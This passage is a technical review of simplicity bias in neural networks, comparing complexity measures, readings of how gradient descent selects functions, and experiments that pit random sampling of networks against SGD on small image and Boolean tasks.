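Program length depends on the programming language, and we can make any particular function simple by choosing the right language. If T is a table of 128 outputs chosen by coin flips, the shortest program that prints T in a language A is almost certainly about 128 bits long. But we can define a language B in which the program "0" prints T and every other program is a "1" followed by a program in A. T then needs only one bit in B, and every other table needs one bit more than in A.

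The usual reply is that describing a function in A takes at most c more bits than describing it in B, where c is the length of a program in A that interprets B. A small c hardly matters for functions whose descriptions run to millions of bits. But in this example the interpreter has to contain T, so c is at least about 127 bits, which is as large as the difference that was supposed to be negligible. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter.

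Language B is obviously contrived, and many people would say A is the natural choice. Carlsmith thinks this response often relies on what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is objective and the various measures of it are all approximations. He doesn't reject this view, but doesn't want to assume it. A writer who doesn't assume it has to say which measure of simplicity they mean.

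Lempel-Ziv complexity has the same weakness. It depends on the order in which a function's outputs are listed, normally counting upwards through the inputs in binary. If we shuffled the 128 rows and used the shuffled order for every function, "copy the first bit" would look like noise, and some table that now looks like noise would become 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The normal order keeps many similar inputs close together, which is a reason to use it for networks that treat similar inputs alike, but not a reason to think that the resulting score measures simplicity in general.

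### Five functions of seven bits

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) treats average sensitivity as a general measure of complexity and cites experiments that link it to how transformers generalise. Average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is easy to calculate for small functions. For majority on seven bits, a single flip can change the output only when three or four of the bits are 1. Each of the 70 such inputs has four bits that would change the output if flipped, so the average is 70 × 4 / 128, or about 2.19.

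The table compares five functions. For each input, we can count the single-bit flips that change the output, and minimum sensitivity is the smallest such count across all inputs. The last column gives the length of the shortest formula that joins input bits or their negations into groups with AND, then joins the groups with OR, and optionally negates the result. Length is the number of input bits mentioned, counting repeats.

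| Function | Has a short program | Average sensitivity | Minimum sensitivity | Shortest OR-of-ANDs formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | Yes | 2.19 | 0 | 140 |
| Parity | Yes | 7 | 7 | 448 |
| Random table | Almost never | About 3.5 | Usually 0 or 1 | About 200 or less |

Parity is simpler than the random table when complexity is measured by program length. By average sensitivity, parity is twice as complex, because flipping any input bit changes its output, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes for inputs of any length. So if both functions fit a network's training data, the claim that training selects the simpler one would predict parity under program length and the random table under average sensitivity.

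In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) say that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse can fail. Parity, for example, has low Kolmogorov complexity but high sensitivity. Evidence that networks tend to learn functions with low sensitivity therefore doesn't show that they tend to learn functions with short programs in general.

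Even two versions of sensitivity can rank functions differently. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, random transformers have essentially no chance of computing a function whose minimum sensitivity is above zero. "Copy the first bit" is such a function, since flipping the first bit always changes the output, but majority is not, because one flip makes no difference when all the bits are 1. The theory therefore predicts that transformers are practically unable to learn to copy the first bit, even though that function is about as simple as possible on most other measures.

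In the paper's experiments, transformers did learn it at practical input lengths. Either "long enough" means longer than the inputs people use, or SGD can find functions that random sampling would practically never find. If the second is right, the result also counts against the sampling reading.

Researchers are still proposing new measures of complexity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* objects that earlier work used sensitivity as a stand-in for complexity without first defining complexity, and proposes a definition based on derivatives. A function counts as complex if its highest-order derivative has a high order and is large compared with the others. The definition covers functions of one variable whose derivatives exist, so it does not directly apply to ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks.

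### How a compact algorithm could improve the training score

Carlsmith's other complaint is about the word "selects". He is most convinced by the argument that a simplicity bias arises because compact algorithms free parameters for other uses. Suppose a network has ten hidden units and two jobs to do. One algorithm for the first job uses four units and another uses eight. If the second job needs five units, only the compact algorithm leaves room for it. Gradient descent would then favour the compact algorithm because it allows a lower overall loss, without any separate preference for simplicity.

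The argument depends on parameters being scarce. In a network with 100 hidden units, both algorithms leave plenty of capacity unused and the advantage disappears. The image networks that memorised 50,000 random labels had much spare capacity when trained on real labels, so scarcity probably explains little about why they generalised. Scarcity is a more plausible explanation for a language model that has too much text to memorise.

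Scarcity also favours only parameter simplicity directly. Carlsmith extends the argument to re-writing simplicity to the extent that the two are correlated. The correlation may be weak, since in the example with majority and parity, the two functions had programs of equal length but a sevenfold difference in parameters.

Carlsmith contrasts this route with a bias that exists before the score has any influence on training. The Oxford group's work on random networks could be evidence for such a bias. He suspects that the theoretical bound behind that work is nearly vacuous, for the reasons given earlier, but he finds the measurements with Lempel-Ziv complexity more substantive.

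### What each reading of "selects" predicts

The sampling, ordering and tie-breaking readings also make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the training procedure.

| Reading | Use a different optimiser | Train for longer | Change the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Little change | No change once the network fits the data | Matters only if it changes the prior over functions |
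| Ordering | Matters if the new optimiser learns patterns at different relative speeds | More complex functions, until the error is gone | Large weights blur or remove the stages |
| Tie-breaking | Can lead to a different perfect fit | Simpler functions, by whatever measure the optimiser favours | Matters in some models but not in others |

The readings differ most sharply on the effect of longer training. Stopping early gives a simpler function on the ordering reading, but a less simple one on the tie-breaking reading, where training needs time to approach the fit it selects.

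Bhattamishra and colleagues found the pattern that the ordering reading predicts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) to zero error on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Average sensitivity rose during training in both designs, as it did when they trained the networks to judge whether film reviews were positive. On the random strings, the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, although both fitted the labels, so the functions they learned depended on the design as well as on the order of learning.

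A different pattern appears in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* followed a network as it learned division modulo 97 from 30% of the possible examples. The network's effective degree, the measure based on fitted polynomials, rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the loss on new examples dropped, and then fell. A researcher who stopped measuring at the peak and one who continued would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the effect of training. The norm of the weights rose throughout, so by that measure the network became steadily more complex even as it began to generalise.

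The starting weights matter for the sampling reading too. When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, random transformers mostly had very low sensitivity and random LSTMs had much higher sensitivity. With the small starting weights that practitioners use, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still lower. A claim that the architecture favours simple functions must therefore specify how the weights are drawn.

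### Agreement between measures in practice

One reply to Carlsmith is that the measures usually agree on the functions networks produce, as they mostly did for the small network that Valle Pérez and his co-authors studied. Carlsmith says that different measures often lead to similar conclusions, but that there could be many reasons for this.

One likely reason the measures of simplicity agree is the choice of functions. The functions that random networks produce most often are nearly constant or depend on few inputs, so their tables compress well, and they have low sensitivity and short formulas. The measures disagree about parity, but random networks almost never produce it, so it has almost no influence on a comparison based on samples. The agreement is enough to support a claim about the kinds of functions researchers have sampled, but it gives much less support to a claim about a new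 kind, because the measures might disagree there too.

### Small weights and short programs

A more ambitious reply is to prove that two of the measures are the same. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, does this for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers over and over and gain one more position of working memory at each step. Looping allows them to run any program. Every weight is a whole-number multiple of a fixed precision δ and no larger than a fixed maximum, while the intermediate calculations are exact. For such networks

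min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)  as K(f) → ∞

where the minimum is over all the networks that compute f. The quantity ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 it is the ordinary norm squared. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The proof turns a network into a program and a program into a network. Each non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the left side. If the left side equals N, the network has at most N non-zero weights. A program can describe the network by listing each of these weights' positions, which takes about log₂ N bits per weight, and values. The program's length is at most N · log₂ N plus an error term proportional to N. Conversely, a network can store an n-bit program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a large matrix. The rest of the network reads the pattern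 and runs the program.

The second direction also has an error term, and it shrinks slowly. Musat's construction uses about n / (log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n) non-zero weights to store an n-bit program, compared with n / log₂ n in the limiting formula. That is over seven times as many for a program of a million bits, and still about twice as many for a trillion bits. At 128 bits the expression is negative, so the construction doesn't cover functions as small as those in the table. A better construction might reduce the error, but the theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit.

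The theorem does not remove the dependence on language. Changing the language changes K(f) by at most a constant, which disappears in the limit, so the theorem holds for every standard choice of language. But it can't determine which of two particular functions is simpler when languages rank them differently. Musat acknowledges this dependence as the main limitation of theories based on program length. He mentions a remedy proposed by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, which measures the length of a program that has access to all the information already available.

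The result also concerns the smallest norm with which a network could compute f, and training may end at a network with far larger weights. Musat does not analyse training. He shows that if training with a well-chosen penalty on large weights reached the best possible outcome, the resulting network would compress the data about as well as the best short program. This is a reason to add such a penalty, but it is not evidence that SGD finds that outcome or that it has a similar bias without the penalty.

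The result also doesn't support the sampling reading. Musat considered looped transformers of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Either almost none of these networks have small norms or almost none ever produce any output, depending on how many non-zero weights they have on average. A theorem about the smallest network for each function therefore doesn't automatically establish how common each function is.

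### Small weights and short formulas

Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), proves an exact result for a much smaller class of networks. These networks have yes/no inputs and one hidden layer, and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. The constants are set so that each hidden unit acts as an AND of some inputs or their negations. The output is an OR of the hidden units, with an optional negation of the whole. The smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights that can express a function then equals the length of the shortest OR-of-ANDs formula, the last column in the table of five functions. The architecture determines this measure, so it doesn't depend on a choice of programming language.

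Mingard drew 10^8 random networks of this kind with four inputs. Functions with shorter formulas tended to come up more often, and formula length tracked frequency much better than Lempel-Ziv complexity did. Parity of four bits has one of the shortest programs, but it never came up. Its probability is about 2 × 10^−11, roughly 700,000 times lower than if all 65,536 functions of four bits were equally likely, so these networks are strongly biased against it.

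Formula length doesn't fully explain a function's prior either. Mingard's calculations show that parity functions are much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length, even when those formulas are fairly short. A penalty on large weights strengthens the preference for short formulas. By his approximation, it multiplies the probability of each function by about e^(−λK), where K is the formula length and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the penalty multiplies the odds of parity on four of the seven bits (formula length 32) over parity on all seven (length 448) by about 64. Because the weights take only three values, Mingard had to train these networks by forms of random and greedy search instead of ordinary SGD, and he notes that these do not capture all the properties of SGD.

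The two theorems make Carlsmith's point more precise. Parity of 20 bits needs over ten million non-zero first-layer weights in Mingard's networks, the most that any function of 20 bits can need. In Musat's networks, a single looped transformer of fixed size can compute parity for inputs of any length. "The function that needs the smallest weights" is well defined in both cases, but parity falls at opposite ends of the two rankings. The ranking depends on the architecture, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Defining simplicity by the weights a network needs therefore makes a claim about a particular architecture precise, but it doesn't support extending the conclusion to a different architecture or to an everyday sense of "simple".

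### Effective degree as a practical measure

One can also set the theory aside and look for a measure of simplicity that works, such as effective degree. It is calculated from a polynomial fitted to the network's output. This polynomial is a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, which are standard curves that wiggle more as their degree rises. An output with a coefficient of 0.8 at degree 1 and 0.1 at degree 3 has an effective degree of 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.1. The result is then averaged over many pairs of data points. Unlike sharpness, effective degree does not change when the layers are rescaled in a way that leaves the function the same.

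In the study where effective degree tracked generalisation better than sharpness, adding it to the training objective as a penalty also improved test accuracy. On CIFAR10, the accuracy of a small image transformer rose from 87.80% to 90.82%, while two methods that penalise sharpness left it at about 87.85%. On ImageNet, the penalty raised the accuracy of a larger transformer from 71.37% to 72.76%, and from 74.42% to 75.01% with a stronger training recipe. Such experiments are more informative than correlations because they show what happens to generalisation when the measure is deliberately changed.

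The gains also suggest that ordinary training had not found functions with the lowest effective degree. If it had, the penalty would have made little difference. Effective degree may therefore be a useful kind of simplicity that ordinary training selects for only weakly.

The success of effective degree doesn't settle what "simple" means. The researchers tried other ways of weighting the coefficients and kept the one that performed best, so they chose the definition partly for its success. The measure also depends on the data. When they drew the lines between random noise instead of real images, the correlation with generalisation became slightly weaker and the penalty worked poorly. They report that the penalty can also fail when the simpler features are easy to exploit but generalise badly. And because effective degree measures smoothness, its success doesn't directly support claims about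 program length.

Teney and colleagues conclude from their work on ReLUs that researchers still need ways to describe inductive biases "beyond 'complexity'" and to say how well a bias suits the data.

### What a testable claim has to state

Carlsmith's objections do not rule out a precise claim. One good model is the earlier experiment with seven input sources and seven output domains, in which SGD and a simplified Muon trained the same linear network. To be that definite, a claim about simplicity needs to specify

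- the measure, and whether it applies to the function, the algorithm or the parameters. In that experiment it was the rank of the shared layer.
- the comparison class, meaning the alternatives that the network could have learned instead. There, they were the functions that fit all 14 training pairings. A claim should also say whether it compares single functions or whole groups, since the answers can differ.
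- the source of the bias, and what should happen when someone changes it. There, only the optimiser changed.
- the size of the effect, on a scale that matters for the conclusion. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 out of a possible 64 after SGD, and only the network trained with SGD handled the unseen pairings. A ratio of probabilities alone can mislead, as in the tanh networks that overfitted despite a strong bias towards simple functions.

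## Does random sampling generalise as well as gradient descent?

Removing the optimiser directly tests how much of the bias comes from it. Guess and Check samples random networks until one gets every training label right, so that network is a random draw from all the perfect fits.

An experimenter can give Guess and Check and SGD the same architecture and training data, and draw the random networks from the same distribution as SGD's starting weights. Any difference in accuracy on new data must come from SGD's updates to those weights. The sampling reading predicts almost no difference, while the ordering and tie-breaking readings allow SGD to do better. But the comparison measures accuracy, not simplicity. If SGD does better, it may have found a simpler function, one with wider margins, or one that generalises better for some reason nobody has identified.

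The volume hypothesis is that random sampling will do well because networks that generalise well fill most of the parameter space occupied by perfect fits. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed it in a 2023 paper. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) quotes their suggestion that the bias towards networks that generalise may come from "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes". Some later papers use the name for a claim about the volume of regions with low training error, whether or not the networks in them generalise.

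In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that the hypothesis is either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test data, so the parameter space and training set alone don't determine it. They attribute the large volume of good networks to a simplicity bias in the prior, which is well defined without a test set. They still find the comparison with SGD informative, because it shows how well the prior alone lets a network generalise on a given task.

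### The cost of guessing

A function that assigns images to one of two classes by coin flip fits n training examples with probability 1/2^n. That is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in four billion for 32. With ten classes and 30 examples, the probability is one in 10^30.

The number of networks Guess and Check has to draw is closely tied to how well random networks generalise. Suppose that random networks which fit n examples get 83% of new examples right on average. Then about 83% of them will also fit the next example, so Guess and Check needs only 1/0.83, or about 1.2, times as many draws to fit n + 1 examples. If they were right only half the time, like coin flips, each new example would double the number of draws. Random sampling therefore needs fewer draws when it generalises well, although the number still grows exponentially until the accuracy gets very close to 100%.

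Peleg and Hein mostly stopped at 32 training images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR10, always with two classes. For zeros against sevens, an easy pair, they reached 128 images. If random networks labelled images like coin flips, fitting all 128 would have taken about 3 × 10^38 draws, more than any computer could make. The experiment's success is good evidence that the architecture has a bias that suits these digits.

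### Parity at 16 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that Guess and Check and other methods without gradients reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when training data was scarce. Guess and Check draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network fits all the training images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. A network of this size can fit all the training images and still get thousands of test images wrong, but Guess and Check rarely found such a network. It also did much better than linear models.

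For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced Guess and Check with searches that make small random changes to a network and keep the improvements. These searches also generalised about as well as SGD. But searching this way does not sample perfect fits at random, and the researchers say in their slides that these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

Chiang and colleagues found that SGD and Guess and Check had similar test accuracy when they compared networks with similar normalised loss. Larger weights alone can lower the loss of a ReLU network that already fits the data, so they divided each network's output by the product of the sizes of its layers, computed the loss from the result, and sorted the networks into bins by this loss. They acknowledge in their slides that without the bins SGD "would perform much much better", because most of the networks that Guess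 and Check found had higher losses.

Comparing networks within bins therefore removes much of the difference one wants to measure. A low normalised loss means the network separates the training images by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights. If SGD's contribution is to find perfect fits with wide margins, comparing it with random networks of equal margin hides that contribution. The result within bins shows how well margin predicts accuracy, but leaves open whether a typical random fit is as good as a typical fit from SGD.

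### The starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison without bins. They used each method to find 2,000 LeNet networks that fitted the same 16 images, eight zeros and eight sevens, and tested them on the 2,008 zeros and sevens in the MNIST test set. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, the average accuracies were nearly equal for this pair of digits, at 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check.

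They then drew SGD's starting weights using the standard Kaiming initialisation, which makes the weights smaller in layers with more inputs. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed the same, because rescaling a layer does not change the classifications.

With the old starting weights, SGD stopped almost as soon as it first fit the data, leaving some images barely on the correct side of the boundary. In a five-layer network without bias terms, drawing weights between −1 and 1 instead of between −0.2 and 0.2 makes the outputs 5^5, or 3,125, times as large. The usual classification loss and its gradient are then close to zero as soon as the classifications are right. With smaller starting weights, the loss is still substantial at that point, and SGD continues to widen the margins.

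In a further test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, but SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95% and improved nearly every one. SGD therefore moved from one perfect fit to another that generalised better. The result also means that networks that generalise this well take up only a small part of the volume of perfect fits on this task, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

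Random sampling still did far better than chance here. With two classes, a learner with no bias would get 50%. From 16 images, Guess and Check scored about 33 points above that, and properly initialised SGD scored about 46 above. The difference looks larger in error rates, which were 17.2% for Guess and Check and 3.7% for SGD.

### Wider and deeper networks

Practitioners usually find that wider networks generalise better, so width is a possible source of the bias. Peleg and Hein varied LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST and ran similar tests on a fully connected network and a small ResNet. SGD generalised better with width in all of them. Guess and Check's results hardly changed, apart from a slight improvement for the narrower LeNets on CIFAR10. The probability that a random network fits the training images also stayed about the same, so the extra width helped SGD find good fits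 without making them more common. The networks SGD found also had wider margins as width increased.

Chiang and colleagues had concluded that width also improves random networks. Peleg and Hein attributed this result to how the loss was normalised. When they divided the output by the steepest slope they measured on the data, instead of by the product of the layers' weight norms, random networks in a given loss bin became less accurate as width increased. The average accuracy without binning, which needs no normalisation, barely changed with width.

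Depth had a different effect. Guess and Check got worse with every added layer, while SGD either got worse or stayed level, depending on the task. Since the two methods mostly changed in the same direction, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do well with plenty of data. The trends for width and depth were the same with 128 images of zeros and sevens.

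They also found that deeper random networks fitted the training images less often, which they take as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. But the lower success rate may instead reflect a stronger bias towards simplicity, of a kind that is useless for this task. The Oxford group cites a proof that, in very wide ReLU networks, extra layers strengthen the bias towards functions that give nearly every input the same label. These functions are very simple, but they can't fit a training set with equal numbers of two classes.

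### Theorems for random sampling

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study random sampling, which they call Guess and Check, in matrix factorisation, where a network fills in a table by multiplying weight matrices. They prove that in this setting, increasing the network's width reduces Guess and Check to the accuracy of a single random network that ignores the training data, while increasing the depth makes Guess and Check generalise perfectly.

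A two-by-two table shows why Guess and Check generalises worse in wider networks. Suppose three entries are known to be 1 and the true table has rank 1, so the missing entry must also be 1. A network with one hidden unit computes each entry as a row weight times a column weight, so any weights that fit the three known entries give 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 for the fourth. With k hidden units, each entry is a sum of k such products, scaled to keep its typical size the same. As k grows, the four entries behave more like independent draws from a bell curve, and the three known ones tell us less and less about the fourth. Guess and Check then fills the gap with a random number centred on zero.

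The width theorem applies when the depth and training data stay fixed as the width grows, and the weights are drawn independently at the usual scale. It covers linear units and some non-linear ones. Gradient descent from small starting weights avoids this problem because it tends towards low rank at any width. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first setting in which anyone has proved Guess and Check inferior to gradient descent.

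When the width stays fixed and the number of layers grows, the network multiplies more random matrices, and one singular value of the product comes to dominate the others. If each layer halves the second singular value relative to the largest, after 20 layers it is about a millionth of the largest, and the product practically has rank 1. The random network's entries then nearly obey the same multiplication rule as with one hidden unit, so the missing entry comes out close to 1.

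This result needs stronger conditions. The argument assumes linear units and a true table of rank 1. The overall size of the product must stay steady as layers are added, and the training data must be informative enough to distinguish one rank-1 table from another. Depth helps here because random deep products tend towards rank 1. If the true table had rank 2, the same tendency would be a disadvantage.

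Both theorems seem to conflict with the experiments on images, where width left random networks unchanged and depth made them worse. The inputs probably explain the difference. The entries of a table have no built-in similarity to one another, so they become independent in a very wide random network. Two photographs of a seven, however, resemble each other, and even an infinitely wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. The labels of some images therefore still help predict the labels of others, and width need not destroy the bias.

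A guarantee for random sampling in ordinary ReLU networks appeared in October 2026. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded range, on condition that it fits the data. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data. With n examples, the share of new inputs on which the random fit is wrong is then at most about

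w · d · W · D / n

apart from logarithms and constants.

The argument relies on counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one. Suppose each layer of the large network has 100 units, and the small network needs 5. Each unit has 100 incoming weights, so a layer has 10,000. To reproduce the small network, we only need to set the 500 weights that lead into its five units, with zeros for all inputs from the other 95. The remaining 9,500 can take any values, because the units they feed have no effect on the small network's five units in the next layer. Having more free weights increases the share of parameter space that computes the simple function, whose prior probability depends on the 500 weights that must be set rather than on all 10,000. Berchenko's calculation then converts that probability into a number of examples.

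Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024 for weights limited to a finite list of values. With continuous weights, a random draw has probability zero of hitting any exact value. Madhow and Wang therefore have to show that the small network still works when each of its weights is changed slightly, which introduces the factor d. They also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the training labels. A randomly sampled network that fits the training data must then reproduce the wrong labels, but it can still be right on most new inputs if few enough labels are corrupted.

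The guarantee supports the idea that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data perfectly can generalise without help from an optimiser. It is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show whether SGD would do better. With a fixed number of examples, it weakens in proportion to W, so it is consistent with the width theorem of Alexander and colleagues. It also depends on there being a small network that explains the data, which is again an assumption about the task.

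### Counting networks instead of drawing them

All the direct comparisons so far used at most 128 images. A 2026 paper by Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang avoided guessing by using methods from molecular dynamics, which physicists developed to simulate the movement of atoms. They estimated how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and performance on new data. Pakman and colleagues report that in many of the models, most of the parameter space with low training loss performed about as well as carefully tuned SGD, or better. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage, since entropy in physics is the logarithm of such a volume. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

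This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang's group had used much larger training sets, and they tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Guess and Check is infeasible at these sizes. In the Pakman group's results, random fits to 300 MNIST images classify about 67% of new images correctly, and fits to fewer images do worse. Going from 30 to 300 images therefore multiplies the number of draws needed by at least 1.5 for each added image, or by more than 10^47 in total.

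They made the problem countable by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Pakman and colleagues estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced in 2001 to count the states of physical systems. It takes a random walk through the settings, starting from the guess that all the groups (A, Q) are the same size, and corrects the guess as it goes:

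1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the training and test accuracy of the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(old group) / g(new group), using the current estimates, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. If the new group's estimate is 100 times the old one's, the walk moves only 1% of the time.
3. Multiply the estimate for the group where the walk now is by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to that group's count of visits. Groups that the walk visits often thus become harder to enter.
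4. When every group has had nearly the same number of visits (at least 80% of the average, say), reset the counts, replace f by its square root and go on.

The estimates are right when the walk spends equal time in every group, because the penalty on large groups then exactly offsets their size. A group that contains a tiny fraction of all networks gets as many visits as a huge one, so the method can measure volumes that random draws would never reach. The walk uses the test labels only to sort networks into groups, not to search for accurate ones.

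To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a window about ten points wide. They split the window into overlapping parts, ran a walk in each part on a separate graphics processor, and exchanged networks between neighbouring walks. They placed the window by trial and error, so they could in principle have missed a larger peak far outside it.

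The number of networks with no training errors peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on either side. A network drawn at random from these would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak, so the peak gives the accuracy of random sampling. The comparison was with BinaryConnect, which trains the same networks by adjusting continuous weights but uses only the signs of those weights to compute the output. It was run once with the full training set at every step and once with mini-batches of 5, 30 or 60 images. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly by random sampling, full-batch training and mini-batch training, in that order. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many units in its fully connected hidden layer.

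| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
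| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Training beat random sampling in every case. For the base network on MNIST, full-batch training's lead shrank from 30.2 points with 30 images to 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large gap and Yang's group found none.

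The gap shrank between 30 and 300 images in all twelve comparisons, but it grew between 300 and 600 in four of them. The largest increase was for the deeper network on MNIST, where full-batch training's lead rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The other three increases were about a point or less. Repeated training runs often differed by several points, so these three increases and some of the decreases may be noise.

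A more serious problem is that points of accuracy may be the wrong unit. Two methods that both improve towards 100% must get closer in points, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other. On MNIST, random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training at 30 images, 2.0 times at 300 and 2.2 times at 600. The ratio was also higher at 600 images than at 30 for the other two MNIST networks. On Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three networks, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. The claim that more data makes the optimiser less important therefore holds on both datasets when the gap is measured in points, but only on Fashion-MNIST when it is measured as a ratio of errors.

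Mingard and colleagues found in 2020 that the two methods generalised almost equally well with 10,000 MNIST images. This fits the proposed trend, though they relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. Nobody has directly measured the gap at sizes between 600 images and those at which Yang's group saw it disappear, and the two groups used different networks and methods. The trend is therefore a plausible way to reconcile the results, but it is an extrapolation.

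The effect of width on the volume of good networks seems to depend on the kind of network and the task, which is another reason for caution. Random sampling did slightly better with the wider network in five of the six comparisons. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width made no difference to random sampling, and in matrix factorisation, greater width severely harmed its performance.

In the table, full-batch training did at least as well as mini-batches in 16 of the 18 cases. Mini-batches did only slightly better in the other two, both on Fashion-MNIST with 600 images. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling therefore can't come from the noise of small batches, which agrees with the earlier finding that full-batch training with regularisation can match SGD. But both versions used Adam, which can settle on different functions from plain SGD, so the gap between plain SGD and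 random sampling might be a different size.

As the training set grew, the peaks in the counts narrowed, and random fits differed less from one another. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) propose a related explanation for why more data helps. A network trained on a large dataset also fits any small part of it, but training on the small part never finds that network. They suggest that this is because the network takes up too little volume among the fits to the small dataset, and that adding data changes which fits have large volumes.

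Even with these methods, the experiments differ greatly from the systems people use. The largest network Pakman and colleagues used in their counts has 151,862 weights, each with two possible values. Every step of the walk requires testing the network again on all the training and test images, and the longest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walker. Pakman and colleagues present binary networks as a way to isolate effects that are otherwise hard to observe, not as a model of modern training. Nobody has compared random sampling with gradient descent on a network close to the size of a current language model.

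## What networks learn when the simplest rule is not the right one

The comparisons with random sampling measured accuracy, which doesn't reveal which rule a network has learned. A more direct test is to train a network on data that two rules both fit, then check which one it uses. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. If the training set contains no polar bears, a simple rule based on colour and a complex rule based on shape both label every photograph correctly. A polar bear has a swan's colour and a bear's shape, so the label the network gives a photograph of one shows which rule it learned. The training data don't favour either rule, so the difference must come from the network's inductive bias.

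Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails on the data people care about. Colour is a shortcut here only because some bears are white. Whether a network's preference for simple cues does harm therefore depends on facts about the world, such as the colours of bears.

### Linear and slab features

Shah and colleagues complained that earlier work had left "simple" vague, so they defined it and built datasets to fit the definition. They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A linear feature is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a boundary with one piece separates them. A slab feature puts the classes in alternating bands, so five bands require a boundary with four pieces.

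In one dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-band features, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label. After training networks with SGD, the researchers shuffled some of the features among the test examples, which removed any connection between those features and the labels. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 of the others changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network with 249 complex features. When the linear feature was missing, networks learned the complex ones perfectly from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the features they had not used.

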